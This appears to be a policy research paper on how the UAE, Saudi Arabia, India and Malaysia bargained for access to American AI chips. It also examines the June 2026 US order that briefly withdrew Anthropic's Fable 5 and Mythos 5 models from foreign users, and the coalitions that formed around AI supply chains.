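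Diversion risk can explain much of the treatment of Southeast Asia, but it can't be the only thing that determines a country's terms. The US listed Singapore as a risky destination even though Singapore had investigated suspected smugglers and allowed American inspections. It had moved the UAE to a better group four months earlier, and the official reasons included military partnership as well as action against diversion. Israel is also a close American partner, but its chip designers can't obtain "authorized" status under the new rule because of the group Israel is in. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for those without separate approval.

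## Negotiated access in the Gulf, India and Malaysia

The UAE won favourable terms under the November 2026 rule through nearly three years of bargaining with Washington. Saudi Arabia, India and Malaysia have also negotiated separately over chips, tariffs or data centres, and each had different things to offer. The order of events in each case helps show whether a government took a given step in return for access, under threat or for its own reasons.

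### G42 gives up its Chinese suppliers

Abu Dhabi wants an AI industry that can earn money after oil. It relies mainly on G42, a technology group whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. In the early 2020s G42 used Huawei hardware and held shares in Chinese companies, including ByteDance. It could also buy Nvidia's best chips without an American licence until the second half of 2023, when Washington extended its licensing rules to the UAE, Saudi Arabia and other countries in the region.

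G42 quickly agreed to distance itself from China. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both the United States and China. A month later the chairman of the House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider restrictions on G42, and by February 2024 the company had sold its shares in Chinese companies. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president joined G42's board. G42 agreed to run its services on Microsoft's cloud, and the two companies signed security assurances that they had worked out with the American and Emirati governments.

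G42 broke with Huawei after the licensing rules and before Microsoft's investment, which suggests that pressure started the process. But the pressure worked only because G42 wanted something that American companies sold and Huawei could not match. In an earlier dispute, the United States wanted Huawei out of Emirati phone networks as part of a $23 billion sale of F-35 fighters and other arms, but the UAE suspended the talks in December 2021. Either Abu Dhabi valued chips more than fighters, or it found one company's suppliers easier to replace than a national phone network. G42 also acted as a company, which left the state free to keep other ties with China.

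G42 was not rewarded immediately. *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, reports that the UAE's ties to China had limited its access to American chips under President Biden.

### The Gulf agreements of May 2025

The United States made the UAE a much larger offer during President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025. The two governments announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, starting with 1 gigawatt in the first phase. Sources told Reuters that the US might let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, but the official announcements did not include a number.

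In return, the UAE promised to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those at home. It also promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the UAE deals. Two months earlier, it had pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. That is $140 billion a year, or about a quarter of Emirati GDP. Most of it would therefore have to come from sovereign funds' existing assets, and the UAE may never invest the full sum.

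The security conditions mainly concern who uses the chips. American companies will operate the data centres, and the compute is reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, according to the US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Emirati organisations that receive controlled technology must accept regular audits, outside validation and oversight by both governments, as the UAE's ambassador, Al Otaiba (2025), said in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*. He called this "nothing new", since the UAE already operates advanced American weapons and runs a nuclear energy programme under strict safeguards. The comparison is fair, because the UAE gave up enrichment and reprocessing altogether in a 2009 agreement with the United States, which few buyers of nuclear technology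 have done.

The US Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* commits both governments to making it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States, so the UAE got more than chips. An investment that looks like a payment for chips may therefore be partly one the funds wanted to make anyway.

Saudi Arabia made its deal through Humain, an AI company that its sovereign fund owns and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs. In May 2025 Nvidia announced plans to supply Humain with hundreds of thousands of chips over five years, starting with 18,000. Saudi Arabia had been investing in Chinese AI a year earlier, so American chips had at least become a much larger part of its plans.

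### What the Gulf received

Delivery was slower than the announcements implied. The National (2025) reported in July that some White House officials wanted to examine the UAE deal more closely because they worried about the spread of American technology. In November 2025 the United States allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements (US Commerce Department, *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) treats the approval as a central part of what it calls compute diplomacy.

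The approved quantity was modest. Humain's latest plans allow 14 megawatts for about 6,000 chips of the same generation, or 2.3 kilowatts each. At that rate, 35,000 chips would need about 80 megawatts, or 8% of the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi. American companies in the UAE had separate permission. Microsoft, for example, said in November 2025 that it had licences to ship the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip.

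The UAE made a large gain in July 2026, when BIS moved it into the same country group as close American allies. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 can now buy advanced chips without a licence until 6 April 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026). To keep buying without a licence after that date, they must become American companies, a condition the rule doesn't define. Eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, also received licence-free status for their Emirati projects.

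Saudi Arabia has received less. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports an agreement in October for about 27,000 chips. The first 6,000 are due to be installed from the last quarter of 2026. Fifty of the planned 84 megawatts are for an unnamed American customer.

The UAE's position is much better than in 2024, when American officials were holding back chips. In early 2023, though, G42 could buy Nvidia's chips without a licence and also use Huawei equipment. It has since given up Huawei and accepted audits, and has recovered a version of its earlier freedom for nine months. This is more than a return to where it started, because the chips are better and the plans far bigger than in 2023, but the United States created much of the shortage it later eased.

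Since then, the UAE has tied itself more closely to American AI. OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services, and regional funds were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*. The Abu Dhabi fund MGX has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Core42 is expanding data centres in New York and Minneapolis. In an interview with EnterpriseAM, Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute argues that the Gulf gains autonomy over time by becoming part of America's compute infrastructure. That is possible, because American companies that depend on Gulf money would lobby against a cut-off. But a US government that wanted to punish Abu Dhabi could also freeze its assets in the US. In the participation condition, these investments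 may lower p, the chance of withdrawal, while raising L, the loss if it happens.

### India's objections and its turn to Pax Silica

India wanted to buy American chips in large numbers, without a cap and without joining an alliance. The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 placed it in the middle tier, where imports were capped, even though BIS had moved India into its group of close partners in 2018, eight years before the UAE. The India Electronics and Semiconductor Association, an industry body, expected little effect at first but warned that large data centres planned for later years might be delayed or scaled down. A cap of 50,000 chips would have covered the Indian government's own programme, which had about 38,000 processors by early 2026, but left little for private companies such as Reliance, which was planning a data centre of a gigawatt or more.

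India had hardly any alternative supplier. After a deadly border clash with China in 2020, it banned TikTok and many other Chinese apps and restricted Chinese investment, and in 2021 it left Huawei out of its 5G trials. An Indian ministry would find it very hard to defend buying Huawei's Ascend chips. India could try to design its own chips, as it did with supercomputers, but its factories are years from making advanced AI chips.

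Once the Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, India could buy as many AI chips as it could afford, and the bargaining moved to tariffs. In August 2025 the United States raised its tariff on Indian goods to 50%, including a 25-point penalty for buying Russian oil. A joint statement of 6 February 2026 set out a framework for a trade deal with an 18% tariff. India said it intended to buy $500 billion of American energy, aircraft, technology and other goods over five years. The two governments also promised more trade in graphics processors and cooperation on export controls, though the statement doesn't specify what India would have to control.

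India joined Pax Silica, the American-led grouping on the AI supply chain, at its AI summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. The grouping had started without India two months earlier, and the opposition Congress party had attacked the government for being left out. India and the United States also signed a statement on an AI partnership, which covers investment in data centres and access to processors. Neither document promises India a specific number of chips, and the Pax Silica declaration is not a binding treaty.

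That looseness makes it easier to reconcile membership with strategic autonomy, the Indian doctrine of choosing partners issue by issue without joining an alliance. India remains in BRICS alongside China and Russia and continues to use Russian weapons. By Tran's reasoning about reversible commitments, signing was the kind of step a hedging state should find easiest to take, since India can leave a declaration more easily than it could rebuild a supply chain. The weakness in this position is practical, because a country that votes as it likes at the United Nations can still depend on Nvidia for its data centres and on Microsoft or Google to run them.

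American companies had promised investments in India before it joined Pax Silica. Google announced $15 billion for an AI hub in Visakhapatnam in October 2025, and Microsoft promised $17.5 billion for India that December. Pax Silica can't have caused either decision, and India's market of 1.4 billion people is enough to explain both.

India also stayed off the November 2026 list of five countries. This may reflect its alignment or the lack of Chinese tenants in its data centres. Its diversion problem has instead involved Russia, where an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 servers with advanced AI chips, Bloomberg reported in 2024.

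### Malaysia's permit rule

Malaysia wanted to keep its data-centre boom going. It had approved about RM385.7 billion of investment in data centres and AI infrastructure since 2021, according to The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips* (2026). By November 2026, 55 of 117 approved data centres were operating, as The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* reports. Much of the business came from American cloud companies and much of the rest from Chinese tenants. Nvidia let its cloud partners provide up to 49% of their services to Chinese customers, according to The Straits Times.

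In June 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI) said that AI servers were not on the country's list of controlled goods and that Malaysian law let data centres lease to anyone. In early July Bloomberg reported that Washington was drafting chip restrictions for Malaysia and Thailand, and President Trump threatened a 25% tariff on Malaysian goods. On 14 July the ministry changed its position on export controls, announcing in *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) that anyone sending advanced American AI chips out of Malaysia, or through it, needed a permit.

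MITI relied on a catch-all power in the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which requires exporters to give 30 days' notice if they know or have reason to suspect that an unlisted item will be misused. The announcement required a permit for every shipment, so an exporter who claimed to have no such suspicion might have been able to argue that the power did not apply. MITI described the rule as a way to close gaps while it considered adding the chips to the list of controlled items. It also openly gave avoiding "secondary sanctions on their businesses" as a reason for companies to comply.

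The permit rule was a step that a government under threat could be expected to choose, because it was visible in Washington and placed little burden at home. Data centre operators who buy chips to run them do not want to export them, and the rule did not restrict renting compute to Chinese companies, which was legal and far more valuable. The permit was still a real change, because Malaysia had no specific rule before July 2025 for stopping a shipment of servers to Shenzhen.

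### A trade agreement that never took effect

Three months later Malaysia promised far more on paper. The *Malaysia - United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), which Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed on 26 October, is the clearest written exchange of trade benefits for acceptance of export controls. Under Article 5.2, Malaysia would:

- align with all unilateral American export controls in force, and keep its companies from undermining them or filling the gaps they leave;
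- cooperate in restricting its nationals' dealings with companies on American blacklists;
- explore a system for screening foreign investment for security risks.

The United States committed to much less. If it decided that Malaysia was cooperating, it "may take such cooperation into account" when administering its own controls. On a natural reading, Malaysia would have had to follow each change BIS made, with no say in the change and no right to any chips.

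Malaysia's main benefit was a tariff of 19% and exemptions for some goods. It agreed to facilitate about $70 billion of investment in the United States over ten years. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on Malaysia also lists $150 billion of purchases of American semiconductors, aerospace components and data-centre equipment. According to Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States*, the deal met a strong backlash in Malaysia, and even the trade minister at the time acknowledged it was lopsided.

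On 20 February 2026, the day India joined Pax Silica, the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that the agreement was meant to soften. Johari, the new trade minister, declared the agreement "null and void" on 15 March. His government backed away from the statement the next day, then confirmed it on 17 March, according to CSIS's *The Latest on Southeast Asia*. But RANE (2026) pointed out that neither side had given formal written notice of termination.

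The agreement was still unratified in November 2026, according to VietnamPlus' *Malaysia steps up tariff talks with US to cap duties at 19%*. It takes effect only after both sides certify that they have completed their legal procedures, so Malaysia has no treaty obligation to align with the chip controls.

Both governments still cite the parts of the agreement that suit them. On 25 November the United States proposed a new tariff of up to 18% on Malaysian goods, under a different law. Malaysiakini's *US proposes tariffs of up to 18pct on Malaysian goods* reports that it might raise this to 25% if it finds the consultations and Malaysia's commitments under the agreement unsatisfactory. Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* reports Johari's reply that Washington had promised 19% and that all the tariffs together must not exceed that. The final rate is due in the first quarter of 2027. Until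 then, Malaysia has a reason to please Washington that is unrelated to its chip supply, so we can't infer much about its view of the controls from its strict enforcement this winter.

### Huawei and the state cloud

Malaysia had a usable alternative to US chips for one project. In May 2025 it announced a national AI system with 3,000 processors, described as the first use of Huawei's AI chips and servers outside China. The trade ministry then stressed that Malaysia would comply with applicable export controls while keeping its sovereignty over AI policy, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council. The government returned to the idea of a national system on a larger scale in its 2026 budget, which set aside RM2 billion (about $486 million) for a state-controlled AI cloud to hold classified and personal data.

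In September 2026, people familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that Malaysia's government was leaning towards Huawei's Ascend 910C for the cloud. Malaysia would have been the first government outside China known to choose Chinese AI chips over American ones, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*. BIS had named the 910C in its 2025 warning.

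The attraction was legal as well as technical. According to a report relayed by Newspim (2026), a South Korean news agency, Anwar was uneasy about the CLOUD Act, an American law that lets courts order American companies to hand over data stored abroad. The state telecoms company, Telekom Malaysia, was to be the main operator and already worked with Huawei. American officials objected that Malaysia would use Chinese equipment to process intelligence from other governments. Malaysian security officials planned talks in Washington later that month, and the government considered another tender in which companies such as Nvidia could take part more directly.

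On 18 November, the day before the new chip rule took effect, the two governments announced they would cooperate on the cloud. The United States said it intended to provide technical help, training and $50 million in financing, about a tenth of the project's budget, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Offers $50 Million to Support Malaysia's Sovereign AI Cloud Initiative* (2026). Malaysia kept control of the design and purchasing, and the data are to stay in its "possession, custody and control", according to The Business Times' *US, Malaysia to strengthen sovereign AI cloud development*. That phrase closely follows the wording of the CLOUD Act, which covers any data an American company possesses or controls, so Malaysian officials seem to have negotiated with that law in mind.

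By early December Malaysia had not announced which chips it would choose. The American offer makes Huawei less likely, but the published terms do not exclude it. On 16 November Anwar said that China had also agreed to cooperate on AI, including technology transfer and training, according to El Balad, an Egyptian news site. In an interview a week after the chip rule came out, he said that Malaysia would enforce the American conditions but would not block Chinese data-centre projects, and that it was open to joining Pax Silica, according to The Rakyat Post's *Anwar* (2026). He added that Beijing was easier to deal with than Washington.

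### What each state could bargain with

| | UAE and Saudi Arabia | India | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Sovereign funds; pledges of $1.4 trillion and $600 billion | Large purchases, little to invest abroad | $70 billion of promised investment |
| Energy | Cheap power; gigawatts planned | Growing supply, heavy demand at home | Supply secured for 12.3 gigawatts of data centres |
| Market | Small at home; a base for serving the region | 1.4 billion people | Small at home; a base for serving the region |
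| Main threat | Iran and its allies | China | American tariffs and chip restrictions |
| Alternative supplier | Huawei, too weak for the planned scale | Almost none it would accept | Huawei for the state cloud; none for the large data centres |

Money seems to explain the size of the Gulf deals. No other state could promise to match each data centre at home with one in the United States. Energy explains less than the announcements suggest, since Malaysia also has spare power and got much worse terms. Energy is also a less secure advantage for the Gulf than it was in 2025. At full size, the Abu Dhabi campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Attacks in March 2026 also damaged two Amazon data-centre zones in the country.

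India's market gave it a different kind of bargaining power. American companies wanted to operate there whatever New Delhi signed, so India could get access without matching investments or resident auditors. In the 1980s, by contrast, it accepted American guards for a single Cray supercomputer.

Malaysia's greatest leverage was its ability to embarrass Washington by turning it down. Three thousand Huawei processors would hardly change the balance of computing power, but the first foreign government to choose them would help Huawei promote them elsewhere. The American offer came about ten weeks after the Bloomberg story, and Trump officials were also working on a counterbid for an Egyptian data centre that Huawei hoped to build. If other governments conclude that talking to Huawei brings an American offer, more of them will talk to Huawei. The offer to Malaysia was small, though, and didn't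 spare it from the chip rule.

### Bought, pressed or already willing

If states had aligned in exchange for access, they should have made concessions after an offer and withdrawn them when delivery stalled. G42 conceded before it had a firm offer and didn't return to Huawei during the long wait for chips. It may still have conceded in exchange for a reward it expected, but its behaviour means that expected access mattered more than access received. Malaysia's behaviour fits an exchange better, because it disowned the trade agreement within a month of losing the tariff relief that was its main reason to sign.

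Pressure explains the timing in the Gulf and Malaysia well. G42's break with Huawei followed the 2023 licensing rules, and Malaysia's permit followed threats of tariffs and chip restrictions. Yet Malaysia kept the permit after renouncing the agreement and tightened enforcement in November 2026, most likely because its data centres still needed American chips. Even if a court ruling removes a tariff threat, dependence on Nvidia lasts until another supplier can replace it.

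The claim that a state would have moved anyway is most convincing for India. It had shut out Huawei and fallen out with China years before Pax Silica existed, and it had joined three of the four multilateral export-control regimes by 2018. American offers and tariffs may have determined when and on what terms India joined Pax Silica, but they didn't create its distrust of Chinese technology. The UAE's motives are harder to judge because of its military ties with the United States. ServerNews, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the permission of July 2026 came after the UAE had helped an American military campaign in the Middle East. Washington may have granted it in return for that help rather than for enforcing export controls. The UAE also relies on American air defences, which gives it reason to stay close to Washington whatever the chip policy.

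None of the four states received an offer without a threat, or a threat without an offer, so comparing them can't separate these explanations. The states also differ in wealth, size, enemies and suppliers, and with only four cases, almost any single difference could explain the results.

The selection of cases makes this worse. Washington bargained hard with states that had money, customers or a large flow of chips, and journalists covered those talks closely. Most non-aligned states have none of these and have received no comparable offer. The Gulf cases don't show what Kenya would do with 35,000 chips, since Kenya can't make a trillion-dollar pledge in return. The cases also aren't independent, because officials in Kuala Lumpur can read the terms Abu Dhabi got.

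Malaysia's choice of chips for the state cloud could at least narrow the possibilities. If it buys American chips once the tariff is settled and no new threat is pending, the offer of help probably mattered. If it chooses Huawei, $50 million and a warning from BIS were not enough to dissuade it, even though its data centres need Nvidia chips.

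## The June 2026 withdrawal of frontier models from foreign users

If Malaysia buys Nvidia chips for its state cloud, the cloud will keep running even if the United States later refuses to sell it more. A ministry that uses an American frontier model over the internet can lose access within hours, because the model runs on the developer's servers and the developer can close the connection. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department began to require a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the newest models of the American developer Anthropic. Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide that day, and Fable 5 became available to the public again on 1 July. The episode was a mild test of how governments react when a supplier withdraws access to AI, since Fable 5 had been public for only three days and few users had probably come to depend on it.

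### Controlling weights and controlling access

Anyone with a model's weights (its learned parameters) and enough chips can run a copy, so the weights are the part of a model most like an exportable good. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 first placed export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). The control lapsed in practice when BIS shelved the rule, and BIS formally removed it in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight.

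A control on weights would not have reached Fable 5's ordinary users. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that when customers use a model over a network, its weights never leave the developer's servers. The customer sends a question and receives an answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the law is unsettled on whether that exchange is an export. As with rented chips, BIS's earlier advice and the remote access bill that the House of Representatives passed in January 2026 suggest that existing law did not clearly cover such exchanges.

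The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company and takes effect at once. BIS had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. This time the department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied the requirement to foreign nationals from every country. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Even a strong legal case would have been little help to a foreign ministry or hospital, because the models became unavailable within hours and a lawsuit takes months.

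Removing the weights control makes the next such order harder to foresee. Under the Diffusion Rule, a government could look up which models Washington considered sensitive, but the export regulations no longer define a class of sensitive models.

### Eighteen days without Fable

The government's reason was that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and officials feared this could give foreign users a tool for cyberattacks. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the method had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that this did not justify recalling a widely used product.

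The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut out Americans too. Its older models kept working.

On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic offers only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. On 30 June it lifted the requirement for both models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and help develop standards for future models.

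Fable 5 came back for users everywhere, but Mythos 5 at first returned only to a set of American organisations. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company was still working with the government to extend access to foreign partners. Information Age, an Australian publication, reported that the country's security agencies had gained access to a preview of Mythos two weeks before the ban and had not regained it. India was also waiting. The legal control on Mythos 5 had ended, but foreign organisations still could not use it without the US government's agreement.

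OpenAI also limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, at the US government's request and without any export order, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). A foreign government that reads only the export regulations will therefore overestimate how secure its access is.

### Protests, requests and decisions

Allies mostly asked for exemptions. The British prime minister's office requested one and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Bertuzzi's *AI takes centre stage at G7* (2026) reports that the European Commission accepted that powerful models could justify restrictions but said these should not discriminate against trusted partners. At the G7 summit in France, President Macron talked with other leaders and technology executives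 about access through trusted partners, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Prime Minister Modi said at the same summit that all democratic countries should have access to models that help them protect critical systems (official record, PMINDIA, 2026).

Most of these leaders objected to having no warning, no say and no better treatment than China got. They did not dispute that a dangerous model might need restricting. Their complaint was about procedural fairness, and Washington could have addressed part of it by consulting its partners before sending the letter.

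Politicians in several countries also called for AI that no foreign government could switch off. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, quotes a range of them, but also shows that the European Union's main policy for technological independence came out nine days before the shutdown. Similarly, Business Today (2026) linked India's support for 12 AI projects to the ban, although in February a Press Information Bureau document had already listed 12 domestic models under development.

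| Measure | Date | Response to the shutdown? |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve domestic AI models in India | Under way by February 2026 | No |
| British programme of £500 million to back domestic AI firms | April 2026 | No |
| EU technology sovereignty package, aiming at €422 billion of investment over a decade | 3 June 2026 | No |
| India–France working group on AI governance | Mid-June 2026 | Yes |
| Indian review of its national AI programme, with a larger budget under discussion | After the shutdown | Partly |
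| Indian government tests of critical code with other models | By early July 2026 | At least partly |

The large sums in the table all predate the shutdown. The working group, which ThePrint describes as a direct response to it, costs almost nothing. The European Commission had not settled how to finance its target, and its proposal would require only about 10% of cloud contracts to meet a strong European sovereignty standard. The shutdown may make large spending easier to defend, but any effect would appear in later budgets.

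India took the most practical steps. *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) reports that the country's IT ministry began testing critical government software with models that its top official, S. Krishnan, called 60–70% as capable as Mythos. The ministry also encouraged departments to reserve at least 15% of their IT budgets for cybersecurity. Telecom Live's *Govt set to revamp IndiaAI Mission, higher outlay under discussion* connects the review of the national programme to the suspension, but the review had not yet produced a new budget.

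Companies' reactions may last longer than governments'. Gupta reports that Indian firms were considering Chinese open-weight models that they could run on domestic servers. Switching models requires a firm to repeat its performance tests, retrain its system and obtain any regulatory approval again, so a firm that switches is unlikely to switch back just because the US government reverses its decision. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* quotes a manager at a software security company who saw a similar "chilling effect" among buyers worldwide. These are impressions from people in the industry, and nobody has yet measured how many customers left.

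None of this kept states away from American-led projects. On 25 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, India's delegation was at the Pax Silica summit in Washington. *India Hopeful on Continued AI Access After US Assurance* (Patel, 2026) reports that 35 states signed a joint statement there supporting trusted partnership and wider access to compute. Signing committed them to little, but they apparently chose not to use the occasion to protest.

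### Preparing for another cut-off

In August 2026 Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey argued that frontier models are becoming part of national cyber defence. Attackers can misuse commercial accounts or download models nearly as good as the frontier ones, so a state that loses access may have to defend itself with weaker tools than its attackers have. In June the United States removed access without notice, without published criteria and, at first, without exempting its allies. Woodward and Rogoyski expect it to do so again.

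Woodward and Rogoyski don't think each state should build its own frontier model. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, compared with about 5 megawatts for Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer. Frontier models also keep getting more expensive, and the two cite projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027.

Their alternative is a layered strategy. States would negotiate guarantees of access, keep domestic computers for running models, store copies of open-weight models, share computing centres with their neighbours, train specialists and maintain ordinary cybersecurity. Organisations would have at least two suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese, and regularly practise switching sensitive work to a model run in their own country. Woodward and Rogoyski give rough costs for some of these measures.

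| What a state would pay for | Indicative cost | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic computers that run models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Against withdrawal of foreign models |
| Open-weight models adapted to national languages and needs | Under $10 million each | Against neglect by large developers |
| Independent testing of models and training for staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Against buying or using models badly |
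| Legal control over data and power to audit AI systems | Modest, mostly for lawyers and officials | Against foreign access to sensitive data |

The basic fallback looks affordable. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run its Kimi K3 model. These would cost about $2 million to $3 million at the $30,000 to $50,000 per chip implied by the estimate for a large cluster. A system for a whole civil service would need many such sets and people to run them, and finding those people may be the harder part for a small state.

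The urgency is less clear. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings, such as outdated software, and that a poor state would gain more today by fixing those. Much defensive work does not need a frontier model. Their case depends on what attackers may be able to do in a few years.

A fallback could make a state more willing to accept American export controls, because it reduces what the state would lose in a cut-off and so makes relying on American models less dangerous. It could also make the state less willing, because it makes refusing American terms less painful. The first effect probably matters more for a government that, like India's, wants American technology but fears depending on it.

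### Whether June was an aberration

Access returned in less than three weeks. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order, whether a reasonable security measure or an excessive one, was not a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at Europe or any other ally. American customers lost the models too, which supports this view of the motive. Motive matters less to a hospital that has just lost a service, but it affects how often governments should expect such withdrawals.

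Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse an instrument once they have shown that it works. They also cite the new process for reviewing models before release and reports that other developers have let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems. They admit that they are generalising from one case, but the delays to Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 after the order support their argument.

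The quick recovery may also be a poor guide to the next dispute. The withdrawal hurt American users and investors as well as foreign ones, and Rozenshtein notes that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry. An order against one country would hurt few Americans. If developers learn to check users' nationality reliably, Washington could keep such an order in place much longer.

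States also had little choice but to wait, because even Krishnan's substitutes were, by his own estimate, a third less capable than Mythos. Their continued cooperation therefore reflects a lack of good alternatives more than trust in Washington.

States dissatisfied with a foreign service can take decades to build a substitute, as satellite navigation shows. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe funded its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with Washington, while Russia revived its system and China built a new one. Together they spent tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski expect similar duplication in AI, but the comparison is imperfect because a frontier model falls behind within months, while a navigation system stays useful for many years. An independent AI supplier would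 therefore have to keep spending to catch up.

### What a credible guarantee would need

India asked for a guarantee while the ban was still in force. Krishnan said after talks in Washington that the Americans had assured India that "access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off". His account is the public evidence for this assurance. Jacob Helberg, the American official he had met, spoke of a "gradual, measured approach" to releasing the models, according to Open Magazine's *US, India Working on Structured Framework for Safe Rollout*.

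The wording protects only access that India already has. A supplier that has promised never to withdraw a model has reason to hesitate before providing it, and in early July India was still waiting for Mythos 5. Five days after Krishnan spoke, the commerce secretary lifted the controls but reserved the right to reimpose them, which is hard to reconcile with a firm promise.

Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to negotiate guarantees like those for energy supplies, with published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if access fails. An Indian technology lawyer quoted by Gupta similarly asks that India be treated as an ally, or at least that the rules be transparent. But Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, notes that the United States has no standard process for judging the security risks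 of frontier models and no proportionate remedies when it finds a problem. Until it has both, it can't tell India or anyone else when it would act.

The US government could not credibly promise never to withdraw a dangerous model, and other governments should not want it to. Narrower promises would be easier to keep. When it suspends public use, it could let vetted cyber-defence agencies in partner states keep their access, and give other users a few weeks to move to another model unless the danger is immediate. A notice period would not change the chance of withdrawal, but it would reduce the damage. Compensation would go further by making the supplier bear part of the cost of its decision.

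Developers would also have to be party to the guarantee. ITPro reports that Anthropic has since withheld a later model, Mythos 5.1, from the British government's AI testing body before release. If that was the company's own choice, a promise from the US government alone would not have prevented it.

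## Who joins the American and Chinese AI coalitions

When the United States withdrew Fable 5 from foreign users in June 2026, the order covered citizens of every country in the American-led Pax Silica, even though the members had signed a declaration that mentioned sharing this kind of technology. In July, China founded its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Membership lists and United Nations votes are the easiest evidence to collect about which states side with whom. But the chip controls depend on whether governments inspect servers and turn away forbidden customers, and they may or may not do so regardless of what they have signed.

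### What Pax Silica offers and asks

Seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026): Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The declaration is not binding. Its main offer is that signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology (*Pax Silica Declaration*, published by the Lithuanian government). The stack includes frontier models, compute, chips, energy and minerals.

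In return, signatories say they understand "the importance of cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies" on sensitive technologies. The text mentions neither China nor export controls, and the word "respective" lets each state enforce only its own rules. Singapore could therefore sign and still say, as it did in November, that it doesn't enforce other countries' controls.

Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, gave few details when journalists asked in December 2025 what members would have to do. He didn't directly answer when asked whether they would have to curtail exports to China, according to Science Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China*. The Carnegie Endowment sees Pax Silica as the front end of an effort to promote American technology, and the initiative's text fits that description better than it fits an export-control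 regime.

A second document, the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026, is more specific about security. The seven founders signed it, along with India, Qatar and the UAE. The text reproduced by Tulsa Today defines sensitive technologies as those whose theft or illicit transfer would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. The declaration contains no control list, licensing procedure or inspections, though a shared definition could eventually lead to a common list like COCOM's. It proposes five working groups, including one on security and one on supply-chain hubs. WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) reports that participants discussed what the groups could deliver in the next six months.

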